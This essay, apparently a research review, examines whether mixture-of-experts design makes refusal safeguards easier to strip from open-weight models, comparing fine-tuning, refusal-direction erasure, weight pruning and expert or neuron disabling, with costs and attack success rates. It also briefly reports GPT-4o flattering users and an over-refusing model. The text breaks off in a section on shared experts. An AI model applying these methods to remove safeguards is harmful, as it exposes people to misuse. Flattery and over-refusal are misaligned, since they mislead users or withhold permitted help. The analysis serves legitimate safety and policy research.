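# Does architectural modularity make safeguards easier to strip from open-weight models?

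## Open-weight models, safeguards and mixture-of-experts design

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its abilities depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Some developers keep the weights private and sell access to the model through a website or programming interface. Others release open-weight models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, whose weights anyone can download, run and change.

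Publishing a model's weights lets users run it on their own machines without sending data to the developer, adapt it to a particular job, and rely on a version that nobody can withdraw. It also lets researchers look inside the model. But the same access lets users strip the model, which means changing its weights or internal activity so that a safeguard stops working while the model stays useful.

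Marbut, Wheeler and Olson note in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) that most leading open-weight models now use a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design. In an MoE model, a small component called the router sends each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts, whereas a dense model uses all its parameters for every token. Some security researchers argue that the MoE design makes safeguards easier to strip, because safety behaviour is concentrated in a small number of experts that an attacker can switch off.

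### What publication gives up

A company that serves a closed model sees every request and answer. It can filter both, watch for misuse, ban accounts, fix weaknesses quickly or take the model down. All of these depend on controlling access to the model, and publishing the weights ends that control. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, treats the loss as permanent. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says people can copy a released model, share it and run it on private systems where no one can monitor it.

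In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI did not have this option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. A developer can stop offering the download, which AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* considers worthwhile because it slows the spread, but existing copies remain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that developers of open-weight models have no guarantee that users will adopt an update.

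A developer can still publish a filter alongside the weights, but it won't stop a determined user, who can choose not to run it. AISI sees some value in such filters against accidental harm and unskilled misuse, and as a component other companies can build into their products.

The only remaining safeguards are those in the weights themselves, and in some models these offer very little protection. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test by SaferAI, a nonprofit, of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use-biology tasks. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it. Z.ai can add safeguards to its own hosted service, but they don't apply when someone runs the weights elsewhere. For tasks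 like these, GLM-5.2 has no refusals for an attacker to strip, so its architecture makes no difference.

### Refusal and missing knowledge

Weights can carry two different safeguards. One is trained refusal, in which the developer trains the model after pretraining to decline harmful requests. The knowledge needed to answer them remains in the model. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) group refusal training with output filters because both restrict what the model outputs but leave the underlying ability intact.

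The other safeguard is to keep the model from learning dangerous knowledge, which a developer can try to do by removing dangerous material from the training text before training starts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance*, training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text from which they had removed documents related to dual-use biology. Their stricter filter discarded about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. The models scored low on questions used as a proxy for knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and the team saw no loss in unrelated abilities. However, the models could use the missing information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool might.

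Filtering training data also protects against some harms better than others. From the studies so far, Casper and colleagues judge that it works best when a developer removes material on a whole field of science or engineering. It does not durably instil tendencies such as refusing harmful requests or avoiding toxic language. They leave open whether it would work for hacking, where the knowledge attackers need is closely related to the knowledge defenders need.

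Unlearning is further training meant to remove knowledge that a model already has. It often works more like refusal training than data filtering, leaving the knowledge in the model. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* that current unlearning methods tend to suppress the expression of hazardous knowledge, so later training, even on unrelated data, can bring it back.

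An attacker who disables refusal uncovers an ability that the model already had. If the safeguard was to keep the ability out of the model, the attacker has to supply it through further training or in the prompt, which takes material and some skill. Switching off an expert cannot restore knowledge that the model never acquired, so the worry about MoE models is mainly about refusal.

### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

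A typical language model is a stack of layers. It represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and every layer adds something to that vector. This running vector is called the residual stream. Each layer has two main parts: attention, which lets a token draw on the tokens before it, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model keeps attention as it is and splits the feed-forward network into many parallel networks, called experts.

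Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, set out the steps for gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models. Take a token whose residual-stream vector after attention is $x$. The layer first rescales $x$ to a standard size, giving $h$. The router then computes one score per expert by multiplying $h$ by a matrix $W$ and adding a constant vector $b$:

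$$s = Wh + b$$

It keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores; call this set $S$. A softmax, a function that turns scores into positive weights that sum to one, gives each selected expert its weight:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{s_j}}$$

Each selected expert $E_i$ processes $h$. The layer adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its weight, and adds the total to the residual stream:

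$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_i E_i(h)$$

Suppose a layer has four experts and $k = 2$, and vectors have two numbers instead of the thousands in a real model. The token enters the layer as $x = (5, 3)$. The scores and the experts' outputs below are invented.

| Expert | Score | Selected? | Weight | Output | Weighted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | yes | 0.73 | (2, 0) | (1.46, 0) |
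| B | 0.1 | no | – | – | – |
| C | 1.0 | yes | 0.27 | (0, 4) | (0, 1.08) |
| D | −0.5 | no | – | – | – |

The weighted outputs add up to (1.46, 1.08), so the token leaves the layer as (6.46, 4.08). The layer saves computation by not running experts B and D for this token. The next token may have different scores and go to B and D.

Some models apply the softmax to all the scores before choosing experts. In this example, A and C would then have weights of 0.63 and 0.23, and the remaining weight would go unused. Many designs also include shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router's choices. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) write the layer's output as the weighted sum of the selected routed experts' outputs plus the unweighted sum of the shared experts' outputs.

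According to *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026), gpt-oss-20b has 24 layers with 32 experts each and uses 4 per layer for each token, while Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers with 128 experts each and uses 8. A token in gpt-oss-20b therefore passes through 96 of the model's 768 experts, and processing it uses about 3.6 billion of the model's 21 billion parameters. Within one layer, the router can choose from 35,960 sets of four experts.

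Much of the network, though, does not depend on the router's choice. Every token passes through the same embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors), the same attention, the same rescaling steps and the same output head, which turns the final vector into a prediction of the next token. In models with shared experts, every token passes through those too. The experts only add to the residual stream, and in the toy example most of the final vector was there before any expert ran. A behaviour such as refusal could therefore depend on the routed experts, on the common parts or on both, and the architecture alone does not determine which.

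### Three meanings of "modular"

People call MoE models modular in at least three senses, and the case against them gets some of its plausibility from sliding between these.

In the simplest sense, modularity means sparse routing, where each token uses a few experts out of many. Every mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is modular in this sense by construction. A stronger sense is specialisation, where particular experts come to handle particular subjects or behaviours during training. In the strongest sense, a developer decides in advance what a module is for and trains it accordingly. Roland and colleagues do this with a method called GRAM, which adds small modules to a dense network and uses labels on the training data to decide which module learns from virology texts, for example, and which from cybersecurity texts. Their network has no learned router. Jin and colleagues work with MoE models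 and move hazardous knowledge into added experts that the developer removes before release.

Sparse routing alone does not make experts specialised enough to separate one function cleanly from the rest. The clearest evidence comes from Wang, Bhagia and Min, who trained two MoE models with the same architecture on the same trillion tokens. One had the standard training objective. For the other, EMO, they required all tokens in a document to choose their experts from a common pool, because a document usually keeps to one subject. They then kept only the experts most relevant to a given subject and tested each model on it. With a quarter of the experts left, EMO lost about 1 percentage point and the standard model about 10. With an eighth left, the losses were 3 and 15. The routing was equally sparse in both models, so the difference must come from training.

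The EMO experiment tests whether a few experts are enough to handle a subject, but the safety argument depends on whether a few experts are necessary for refusal. A standard MoE model could fail badly when restricted to a quarter of its experts and still lose one particular behaviour when someone alters a handful of them. The EMO result therefore suggests that the claim about refusal can't be inferred from the MoE architecture alone, but it does not refute that claim.

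*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) explains expert specialisation in ordinary MoE models as a by-product of how the whole model arranges its vectors. The router's scores are a linear function of a token's vector, so tokens with similar vectors must get similar scores and tend to go to the same experts. The paper reports that the resulting patterns are hard for people to interpret. When two different models answered the same mathematics question, their patterns of expert use overlapped no more than when they answered entirely different questions. For safety research, this account implies that if harmful requests produce similar vectors, they will tend to reach similar experts, whether or not those experts have anything to do with refusing.

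Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, propose that each expert handles a scattered set of narrow topics instead of one coherent field. They argue that topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering, and that training usually includes a penalty for uneven use of the experts, which pushes tokens from the same text to different experts. To test the idea, they took the 20 input features that best predicted each expert's selection and grouped them by meaning. If every expert had a single field, its features would fall into one cluster. In gpt-oss-20b they fell into 11.3 on average, compared with about 16.6 expected under random assignment, which indicates weak thematic order.

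Other researchers do find experts that favour certain domains, and *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the findings. It examines individual neurons in six models and identifies the 1% that contributed most to each domain, such as medicine or code. The 10% of experts with the most of these neurons held between 53% and 84% of them, compared with the 10% that an even spread would give. The same experts also held neurons important to other domains, so domain-specific computation is both concentrated and mixed. If refusal follows the same pattern, an attacker might find much of it in a few experts, but disabling them might also damage other abilities. However, refusal cuts across subjects, so results for medicine or code may not carry over to it.

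### Measuring a stripped model

Nearly all the evidence on stripping safeguards comes as two numbers, the attack success rate and utility. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully, as scored by a judge. Utility is how well the modified model still performs ordinary tasks.

The judge may be a person, a simple search for certain phrases or, most often now, another language model. Marbut and colleagues used a language model to sort answers into refusals, full responses and non-responses (including incoherent text). It agreed with human raters on 85% of a sample of 750 answers. That is respectable, but the remaining disagreement makes a difference of a few points between two models hard to interpret.

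Comparing results across studies is harder still. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that published attack success rates often measure different things. One study counts a single attempt per request while another counts the best of many, and studies also differ in the requests they test and their standards for harm. A rate of 65% for one method and 40% for another therefore does not by itself mean that the first method is better. The paper covers attacks through prompts, not changes to weights, which need a different setup, but studies of stripped models also rely on test requests and judges, so they have the same problem.

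Tests of tampering need to measure a model's general abilities as well as its safeguards, because a broken model can still score as harmful. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as successfully tampered with only if its safeguards weaken while its general abilities largely survive. Its main comparisons allow a relative loss of at most 10% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Without that limit, some models scored as very harmful although their abilities had degraded so far that they might be of little practical help. Results also depend on the choice of safety test. The study's main harmfulness score correlated with three alternatives at 0.54, 0.66 and 0.71, so the tests tend to agree, but not closely enough to be treated as interchangeable.

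### The argument in five premises

In *GateBreaker*, Wu, Behrouzi and colleagues make the case against MoE models directly. They write that because different inputs go to different experts, safety alignment ends up "concentrated within a subset of experts", and the safety problems of dense models are "likely amplified". Drawing a conclusion about publishing weights from this requires five premises.

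1. **Refusal depends on a few experts.** It is not enough that some experts are busier when a request is harmful. Changing them has to reduce refusal, and changing a similar number of other experts has to have much less effect. "A few" also needs a figure, given that gpt-oss-20b has 768 experts.

2. **An attacker can change these experts without ruining the model.** The more unrelated work an expert does, the less likely this becomes. Here the findings on mixed experts count against the argument, and utility scores are the test.

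3. **Doing so costs less than stripping a comparable dense model.** This premise is easy to overlook, because a cheap attack on an MoE model seems alarming on its own. AISI already describes refusal training as often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights, and does not limit that to one architecture. An MoE model would have to be cheaper to strip than something that is cheap already.

4. **Available defences do not close the gap.** A developer might train refusal to survive changes to the weights, or leave no dangerous knowledge for an attacker to uncover. If such measures protect MoE models as well as they protect dense ones, the architectural weakness is real but curable.

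5. **The remaining difference is large enough to matter for release.** Publication is irreversible, so a developer has to assume that someone will try to strip the model. If that person would succeed within a day against either design, saving a few hours changes nothing about whether to publish. It would matter if the MoE design put stripping within reach of people who could not otherwise manage it, or defeated a safeguard that would have held in a dense model.

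## What easier to strip means, and how cheap it is in dense models

Whether safeguards are easier to strip from MoE models than from dense ones depends on six factors: computing time, hardware, the examples an attacker has to collect or write, the skill required, the number of parameters changed, and the utility lost. The hardware needed depends mainly on how much memory the model fills.

Stripping a safeguard can require removing few weights and still take specialist work. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, made two of Meta's dense Llama-2 chat models stop refusing by removing less than 3% of their weights. The right weights were hard to find because many that matter for refusal also matter for ordinary tasks. When the team ignored that overlap and removed the weights most important for refusal, the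 smaller model's accuracy on ordinary tasks fell from 0.58 to about 0.35.

In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned every weight in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new examples, and it is a routine skill among developers. They used 100 examples and about an hour on one graphics processor (GPU).

The number of parameters changed is a poor measure of effort, since a computer alters a billion numbers almost as easily as a million. It is more useful as evidence of how concentrated refusal is. A compact change is also easier to share. According to *Badllama 3* (2024), someone who has stripped the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3 can share the change as a file of under 100 megabytes, which other people can add to their own copies. Those people need almost none of the data, skill or computing time that the first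 person needed.

### The difference at issue

Let $C(h,u)$ be the lowest cost at which someone can make a model answer a share $h$ of harmful test requests harmfully while it keeps a share $u$ of its original utility. The quantity at issue is then

$$\Delta(h,u) = C_{\text{dense}}(h,u) - C_{\text{MoE}}(h,u)$$

If $\Delta$ is positive, the MoE model is easier to strip. Fixing $u$ removes lost utility from the comparison. Five requirements remain, each with its own $\Delta$ in its own unit, such as hours, gigabytes or examples. If some of these differences are positive and others negative, neither design is easier to strip in general, and the answer depends on which requirement a given attacker cannot meet.

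We compare the lowest costs because attackers can choose their method. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) shows that the same kind of fine-tuning works on both dense Llama 2 models and Mixtral, an MoE model. Marbut and colleagues suppressed refusal in three MoE models with a method others had developed for dense ones, reaching attack success rates of 65% to 95%. An attack aimed at particular experts therefore lowers $C_{\text{MoE}}$ only if it is cheaper than these general methods.

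It is also unclear which dense model to compare an MoE model with. An attacker normally needs enough memory for all of gpt-oss-20b's experts, so the hardware is roughly what a dense model of the same total size, 21 billion parameters, would need. But gpt-oss-20b uses only 3.6 billion parameters for each token, so its computing time per token is closer to that of a dense model of that size. It therefore needs less computing time than the larger dense model but more hardware than the smaller one.

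The two models should also have had similar safety training, which varies widely among dense models. Yang and colleagues found that, before any tampering, Llama-2 chat models answered none of their forbidden test questions and Falcon-7B answered a quarter of them.

### Fine-tuning dense models

Three studies from October 2023 showed that a small amount of fine-tuning can strip the safeguards from a dense model. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested Llama-2-7b-Chat on 330 harmful requests based on the uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4, as judge, gave its worst rating to 0.3% of the original model's answers. That share rose to 50% after fine-tuning on 10 harmful examples and to 80% after 100. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, on 10 harmful examples raised its share from 1.8% to 88.8% and cost less than $0.20 through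 OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

Even harmless data weakened the safeguards somewhat. Fine-tuning the Llama model for one pass through Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, raised its harmfulness rate from 0.3% to 16.1%. Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes" to a model.

Yang and colleagues found the problem in dense models from five organisations. They fine-tuned eight models on harmful examples and tested them on 200 questions from categories that the examples did not cover. Before fine-tuning, the models violated their safety rules on 0% to 25.5% of the questions. Afterwards, they did so on 98% to 99.5%. Meta had used about 100,000 examples in the safety training of Llama-2-13B-Chat, but fine-tuning on 50 harmful ones raised its violation rate from zero to 93%. The fine-tuning examples were all in English, but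 the change carried over to questions in Chinese and French.

The models also stayed useful. Their average scores on six benchmarks changed by −1.0 to +2.6 points, but some individual scores changed more. Falcon-7B's reasoning score fell from 27.2 to 20.8 while its average rose slightly, so a stable average doesn't guarantee that a model has kept the particular ability an attacker needs.

Larger models were no better protected. Lermen and colleagues stripped the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release, using one GPU and spending less than $200 on the GPU and training data. On a set of 783 harmful requests, refusals fell from 744 to 5. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 0.62 to 0.63. The refusal counts show that the safeguard was gone, but not how helpful the harmful answers were.

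The cost has since fallen further. *Badllama 3* reports that the GPU time needed to remove safety training fell from hundreds of hours in 2022 to tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024. Standard fine-tuning removed it from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, and newer methods were faster.

### Refusal inside a dense model

Other researchers looked for refusal in the model's internal activity, focusing on directions in the residual stream. A direction is a pattern across the numbers in a token's vector, and a vector can contain more or less of it. For example, the two-number vector (5, 3) contains 5 units of the direction "right" and 3 units of "up".

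*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) studied 13 dense chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters and found one direction in each that controlled refusal. Erasing it made the models answer harmful requests that they would otherwise have refused, and adding more of it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

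Making this change permanent in a 70-billion-parameter model costs less than $5 in computing. It also requires no harmful answers as training data, which removes much of the data cost. The change affects many parameters because it modifies weight matrices throughout the network, but it alters each matrix in a very simple way.

The models lost little utility. In the largest model of each family, MMLU scores moved by no more than 1.4 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by between 1.0 and 3.5 points. This is perhaps because some of its questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss.

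Attack success varied more. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, it was between 78% and 84% for three Qwen models. For three Llama-2 models, it was between 4% and 23% when the prompt included Meta's default safety instructions, and between 61% and 80% without them. Anyone running the model can leave those instructions out, because they are not part of the weights.

Later work found that more than one direction affects refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) examined dense models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. It found sets of up to five perpendicular directions in which each direction, and any positive mixture of them, affected refusal. It also found directions that hardly influenced one another, which suggests that several separate mechanisms contribute. In one small Gemma model, erasing four or more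 of these independent directions together disabled refusal more effectively than erasing the original single direction. However, the team used the same target answers to search for all the directions, so the mechanisms may be less distinct than they appear.

The results don't suggest that having more directions makes refusal harder to remove. Erasing a single direction was often enough to reduce refusal, which wouldn't happen if the directions were backups for one another, although the independent directions found later in the search had weaker effects. Five directions are also very few in a residual stream with 1,536 dimensions in the smallest Qwen model tested and 5,120 in the largest.

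*Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that in models that write out their reasoning before they answer, refusal depends on both the residual stream and the written reasoning. It found that the reasoning partly counteracted a change to the residual stream, but did so less when the model could write new reasoning under the influence of the change. Cost figures from older chat models may therefore be somewhat too low for reasoning models.

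Wei and colleagues' result is the dense-model finding most relevant to the case against MoE models, because it shows that refusal can be concentrated in a small share of a dense model's weights too. Removing less than 3% of the weights raised attack success from zero to over 90%. Finding that refusal depends on a few percent of an MoE model's parameters would therefore not distinguish that model from a dense one.

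The measurements have two weaknesses. The team counted an attack as successful if the answer lacked typical refusal phrases, so a garbled answer could count as harmful. It also required only that accuracy on ordinary tasks stay above 0.5, compared with 0.58 for the original model. That allows a relative loss of about 14%, more than the 10% that Hossain and colleagues accept. But one of the changes left accuracy at 0.58 and still produced an attack success rate of 71% in ordinary use.

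In the same study, the weights that mattered for refusal and those that mattered for ordinary tasks overlapped less in the feed-forward layers than in attention. If this pattern holds in MoE models, whose experts are feed-forward networks, it may be possible to remove refusal from the experts with little harm to ordinary tasks.

The other finding suggests that concentration is not the only reason refusal is fragile. The team fine-tuned a model on 100 harmless examples while freezing the two-thirds of its weights that mattered most for safety. The attack success rate still reached 89%, compared with 94% when all the weights could change. Freezing those weights did little to protect refusal, apparently because fine-tuning created a way around the original mechanism.

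### Why trained refusal is shallow

Refusal training tends to change how an answer begins and leave the rest of the model's behaviour much as it was. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call this shallow safety alignment. They compared models that had received safety training with the base models from which developers had made them. At each position $k$ in a harmful answer, they measured how far the two models' predictions for the next token differed, using a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

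$$D_k = \sum_{v} p_{\text{aligned}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{aligned}}(v)}{p_{\text{base}}(v)}$$

The sum runs over every possible next token $v$, and both probabilities are conditioned on the request and the answer so far. If the models make identical predictions, $D_k$ is zero. In Llama-2 and Gemma, $D_k$ was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that.

The opening words of an answer strongly affect whether the rest is harmful. The base version of Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of test requests. Starting its answers with a short refusal phrase cut that figure to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. When an answer had already begun harmfully, the safety-trained models continued it harmfully more than half the time. This helps explain why fine-tuning strips safeguards so quickly, since it only has to change the first few tokens.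 In one run on the chat version of Llama-2-7B, six updates to the weights raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%.

Qi, Panda and colleagues trace the shallowness to how developers train models. In supervised training, a model imitates answers written by people, who do not naturally write answers that start to help with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and receives a score for each. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training has almost no chance to penalise what would follow one.

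Two more recent papers explain the same effect mathematically. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes it to the token-by-token training objective that the common methods share, which gives early tokens a stronger training signal. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) assumes that models tend to continue a text as it began. If so, later tokens contribute little to the training signal, whichever alignment objective the developer uses.

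None of these explanations involves the router or the experts. An MoE layer changes how the network computes a token's vector, but not which positions in the answer the training signal comes from. The same refusal training should therefore have about as shallow an effect in an MoE model as in a dense one. This is an inference, because Qi, Panda and colleagues measured only dense models.

A safeguard can be shallow in this sense without being concentrated in a small part of the network. A model's refusals could depend only on its first few output tokens, even if it uses parameters throughout the network to produce them.

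Safety alignment is often shallow, but it doesn't have to be. As recently as October 2026, *ShallowDefend* (2026) described the safety alignment of current models as shallow. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety before they answer, and reports that on harmful requests, the difference from the base model stays high throughout the response. This difference measures how far into a response the effect of training extends, though, and someone with the weights may still be able to undo a deeper change with little effort.

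### The ceiling argument

No cost can be less than zero, so the saving from an MoE design can never be larger than the cost of stripping the dense model:

$$\Delta(h,u) \le C_{\text{dense}}(h,u)$$

If stripping a dense model costs $2.50, an MoE model can save an attacker at most $2.50. An expert-level attack that cost 25 cents would be ten times cheaper, but the extra $2.25 would have deterred almost nobody who wanted a stripped model. Likewise, if stripping the dense model takes only minutes of computing time, an MoE model can save only minutes.

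Researchers who develop attacks on dense models have reasoned similarly about their own work. Arditi and colleagues accept that their method makes safeguards slightly easier to strip, but they do not think it substantially changes the risk of releasing weights, because fine-tuning could already remove safeguards. Wei and colleagues make the same point about their own work.

The argument is weaker when the barrier is skill rather than money. A person with a few dollars may still not know how to fine-tune a model, so more people could in principle use an attack that needed no training. But they can also download a modification that someone else has made, so the skill barrier is already low for any popular model.

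The evidence is also better for small models than for very large ones. Hossain and colleagues found an effective attack on all 21 models in their main comparison, but none of those models had more than 8 billion parameters. The largest dense models in the other studies had about 70 billion. For much bigger models, hardware could become an obstacle. An MoE design would not obviously help the attacker with this, since all the experts still have to be stored.

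Modularity can save an attacker little today only because current refusal training is so easy to remove. To take invented figures, suppose a new defence raised the cost of stripping a dense model from $2.50 to $25,000. If the defence worked equally well in a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, the architecture would still make no difference. But if an attacker could get around it by switching off a few experts for $50, the MoE design would save them $24,950 and undo nearly all of the defence's benefit. A weakness that hardly matters today could therefore become important as defences improve.

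That reply does not apply to defences that keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, since switching off experts cannot add knowledge the model lacks. The MoE design would matter most if a model still had the dangerous knowledge and its refusal was hard to remove by fine-tuning but easy to remove through its experts.

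## Whether refusal is concentrated in a few experts

An attacker can remove a model's safeguards through its experts only if refusal depends on those experts. The term "safety experts", common in research on MoE safety, covers three different claims about an expert. Association means that the router picks the expert more often when a request is harmful. Necessity means that the model refuses less without the expert. Sufficiency means that the expert can produce a refusal by itself.

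One of these claims can be true of an expert while the others are false. Suppose an expert handles the vocabulary of chemistry. Requests about nerve agents would activate it, but so would chemistry homework. If disabling it made the model worse at chemistry but left refusal unchanged, the expert would be associated with refusal but not necessary for it.

Premise 1 is a claim about necessity, and testing it takes a comparison. Let $r$ be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, $r_S$ the share after someone disables a chosen set of experts $S$, and $r_R$ the share after someone disables a comparable set $R$. The total effect of disabling $S$ is $r - r_S$. However, disabling any expert disturbs the model, because the router has to send that expert's tokens elsewhere. The effect specific to the chosen experts is therefore

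$$(r - r_S) - (r - r_R) = r_R - r_S$$

Refusal is concentrated if this difference is large for a small set $S$.

### Twelve experts out of 6,144

The most striking figure in favour of concentration comes from *SAFEX* (2025), where disabling 12 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B lowered the refusal rate from 93.6% to 71.6%. The paper calls this a 22% drop, but it is a drop of 22 percentage points, or 23.5% of the original refusals.

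Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts, so the 12 make up only 0.2% of them. But each token has only 48 × 8 = 384 expert slots, one for each expert that processes it. The 12 experts can fill at most 12 of these:

$$\frac{12}{48 \times 128} = 0.2\% \qquad\qquad \frac{12}{48 \times 8} = 3.1\%$$

If the router used all experts equally, each would process one token in sixteen, and the 12 together would fill an average of 0.75 of the 384 slots, or 0.2% again. The team chose experts that harmful requests activate often, so the real share is probably higher, but it cannot exceed 3.1%.

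The team got similar results in three other models:

| Model | Experts disabled | Share of routed experts | Largest possible share of slots | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 | 0.2% | 3.1% | 93.6% → 71.6% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5 | 0.3% | 5.2% | 87.4% → 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 5 | 0.3% | 3.1% | 85.2% → 64.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 | 0.8% | 3.1% | 70.8% → 51.2% |

Measured in slots, these changes are about as large as the one Wei and colleagues made to dense models, where removing less than 3% of the weights nearly eliminated refusal. The changes to the MoE models had a much smaller effect, and all four models still refused more than half of the harmful requests.

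*SAFEX* reports no control for these figures, so $r_R$ is unknown. In a separate test, it reports that a simple classifier recognised harmful requests better from the output of a chosen expert than from that of a random one. However, the chosen experts in that test were a different group from the disabled experts, and an expert's output can reflect a request's harmfulness without influencing refusal.

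In a further experiment that partly fills the gap, the team selected experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B again, without a step meant to make the selection more reliable. Disabling the resulting 15 experts lowered refusals by only 7 points, so the choice of experts evidently matters, not just the number. But the 15 were not chosen at random, and the team did not match them to the original 12 for how often the router used them.

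The team also counted only refusals and did not test the model's ordinary abilities. An incoherent answer would have counted as a lost refusal, so the 22 points may overstate how many harmful requests the model answered.

The same paper's second argument is based on prompts. Rewording harmful requests to evade the safeguards reduced refusals by 48.4 points in Qwen3-30B-A3B but by only 27.8 points in Qwen3-32B, a dense model from the same family. The paper attributes the gap to the MoE design, but the dense model also uses about ten times as many parameters for each token, which could matter just as much. Refusals also fell by only 23.8 points in Mixtral, another MoE model. Moreover, a model's vulnerability to rewording is weak evidence of where in the network its refusals come from.

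### Few neurons, many experts

Wu and colleagues' attack, GateBreaker, had a much larger effect by disabling smaller parts, individual neurons within experts. A neuron here is one of the many numbers an expert computes on the way to its output.

In a test of eight MoE models on more than 300 harmful requests, disabling an average of 2.6% of the neurons in each targeted layer raised the average attack success rate from 7.4% to 64.9%. The rate rose most in gpt-oss-20b, from 1.6% to 80.2%, and least in DeepSeek-MoE, from 22.0% to 53.6%. Two language models judged the answers, and a person checked for gibberish.

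This study does include random controls. Disabling the same number of neurons drawn at random from all experts gave an average attack success rate of 7.8%, almost the same as for the unchanged models. Drawing them only from the targeted experts gave 11.8%. Disabling the chosen neurons raised the rate about 53 points above that stricter control. The effect was also gradual. Weakening the chosen neurons by about a third gave an average rate of 22.4%, and by about two-thirds, 45.0%.

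This is strong evidence that refusal depends on particular neurons, but those neurons were not all in a few experts. In gpt-oss-20b they were spread over as many as 288 of the 768 experts. Confining the changes to a third as many experts lowered the average attack success rate across the eight models from 64.9% to 37.0%. Changing only the first half of the layers also lowered it, to 40.8%.

The paper is inconsistent about whether safety is concentrated in a few experts. Despite the claim in its introduction, a case study of one middle layer in gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-MoE found that the experts used most for harmful requests were also used heavily for harmless ones. The paper concludes from this that "a dedicated 'safety expert' may not exist" and that safety is a distributed function, but an appendix describes safety as localised in specific, heavily used experts. The measurements fit a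 more limited claim, that refusal depends on a small share of neurons scattered across many experts.

That would also explain why removing a few whole experts can have so little effect. Wu and colleagues applied the selection method from *SAFEX* to their eight models and got an average attack success rate of 29.9%. On gpt-oss-20b the rate was 6.4%, compared with 80.2% for their own attack.

The 6.4% doesn't mean that removing whole experts cannot work on gpt-oss-20b. In another test the team removed the experts that harmful requests used most, and the attack success rate climbed as more of them went:

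| Experts removed from gpt-oss-20b | Share of all experts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 6.25% | 15.0% |
| 96 | 12.5% | 32.9% |
| 192 | 25% | 73.8% |

Refusal in this model depends on its most active experts, but an attacker would have to remove about a quarter of all experts to disable most of it. Removing the least active experts instead had little effect on the attack success rate or lowered it. Results differed in other models. Removing a quarter of the routed experts from Huawei's OpenPangu model raised its attack success rate only to 16.6%. In Mixtral, the rate was 56.9% after removing one expert per layer and 21.7% after removing two.

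For gpt-oss-20b, disabling selected neurons in the 96 busiest experts gave an attack success rate of 49.8%, compared with 32.9% for removing those experts entirely. One possible reason is that the router replaces a removed expert with another that may also contribute to refusal, but keeps using an expert that has lost only some of its neurons.

### Routed and shared experts

Four of the eight models also have shared experts. Wu and colleagues disabled neurons in the routed and shared experts separately, with these attack success rates:

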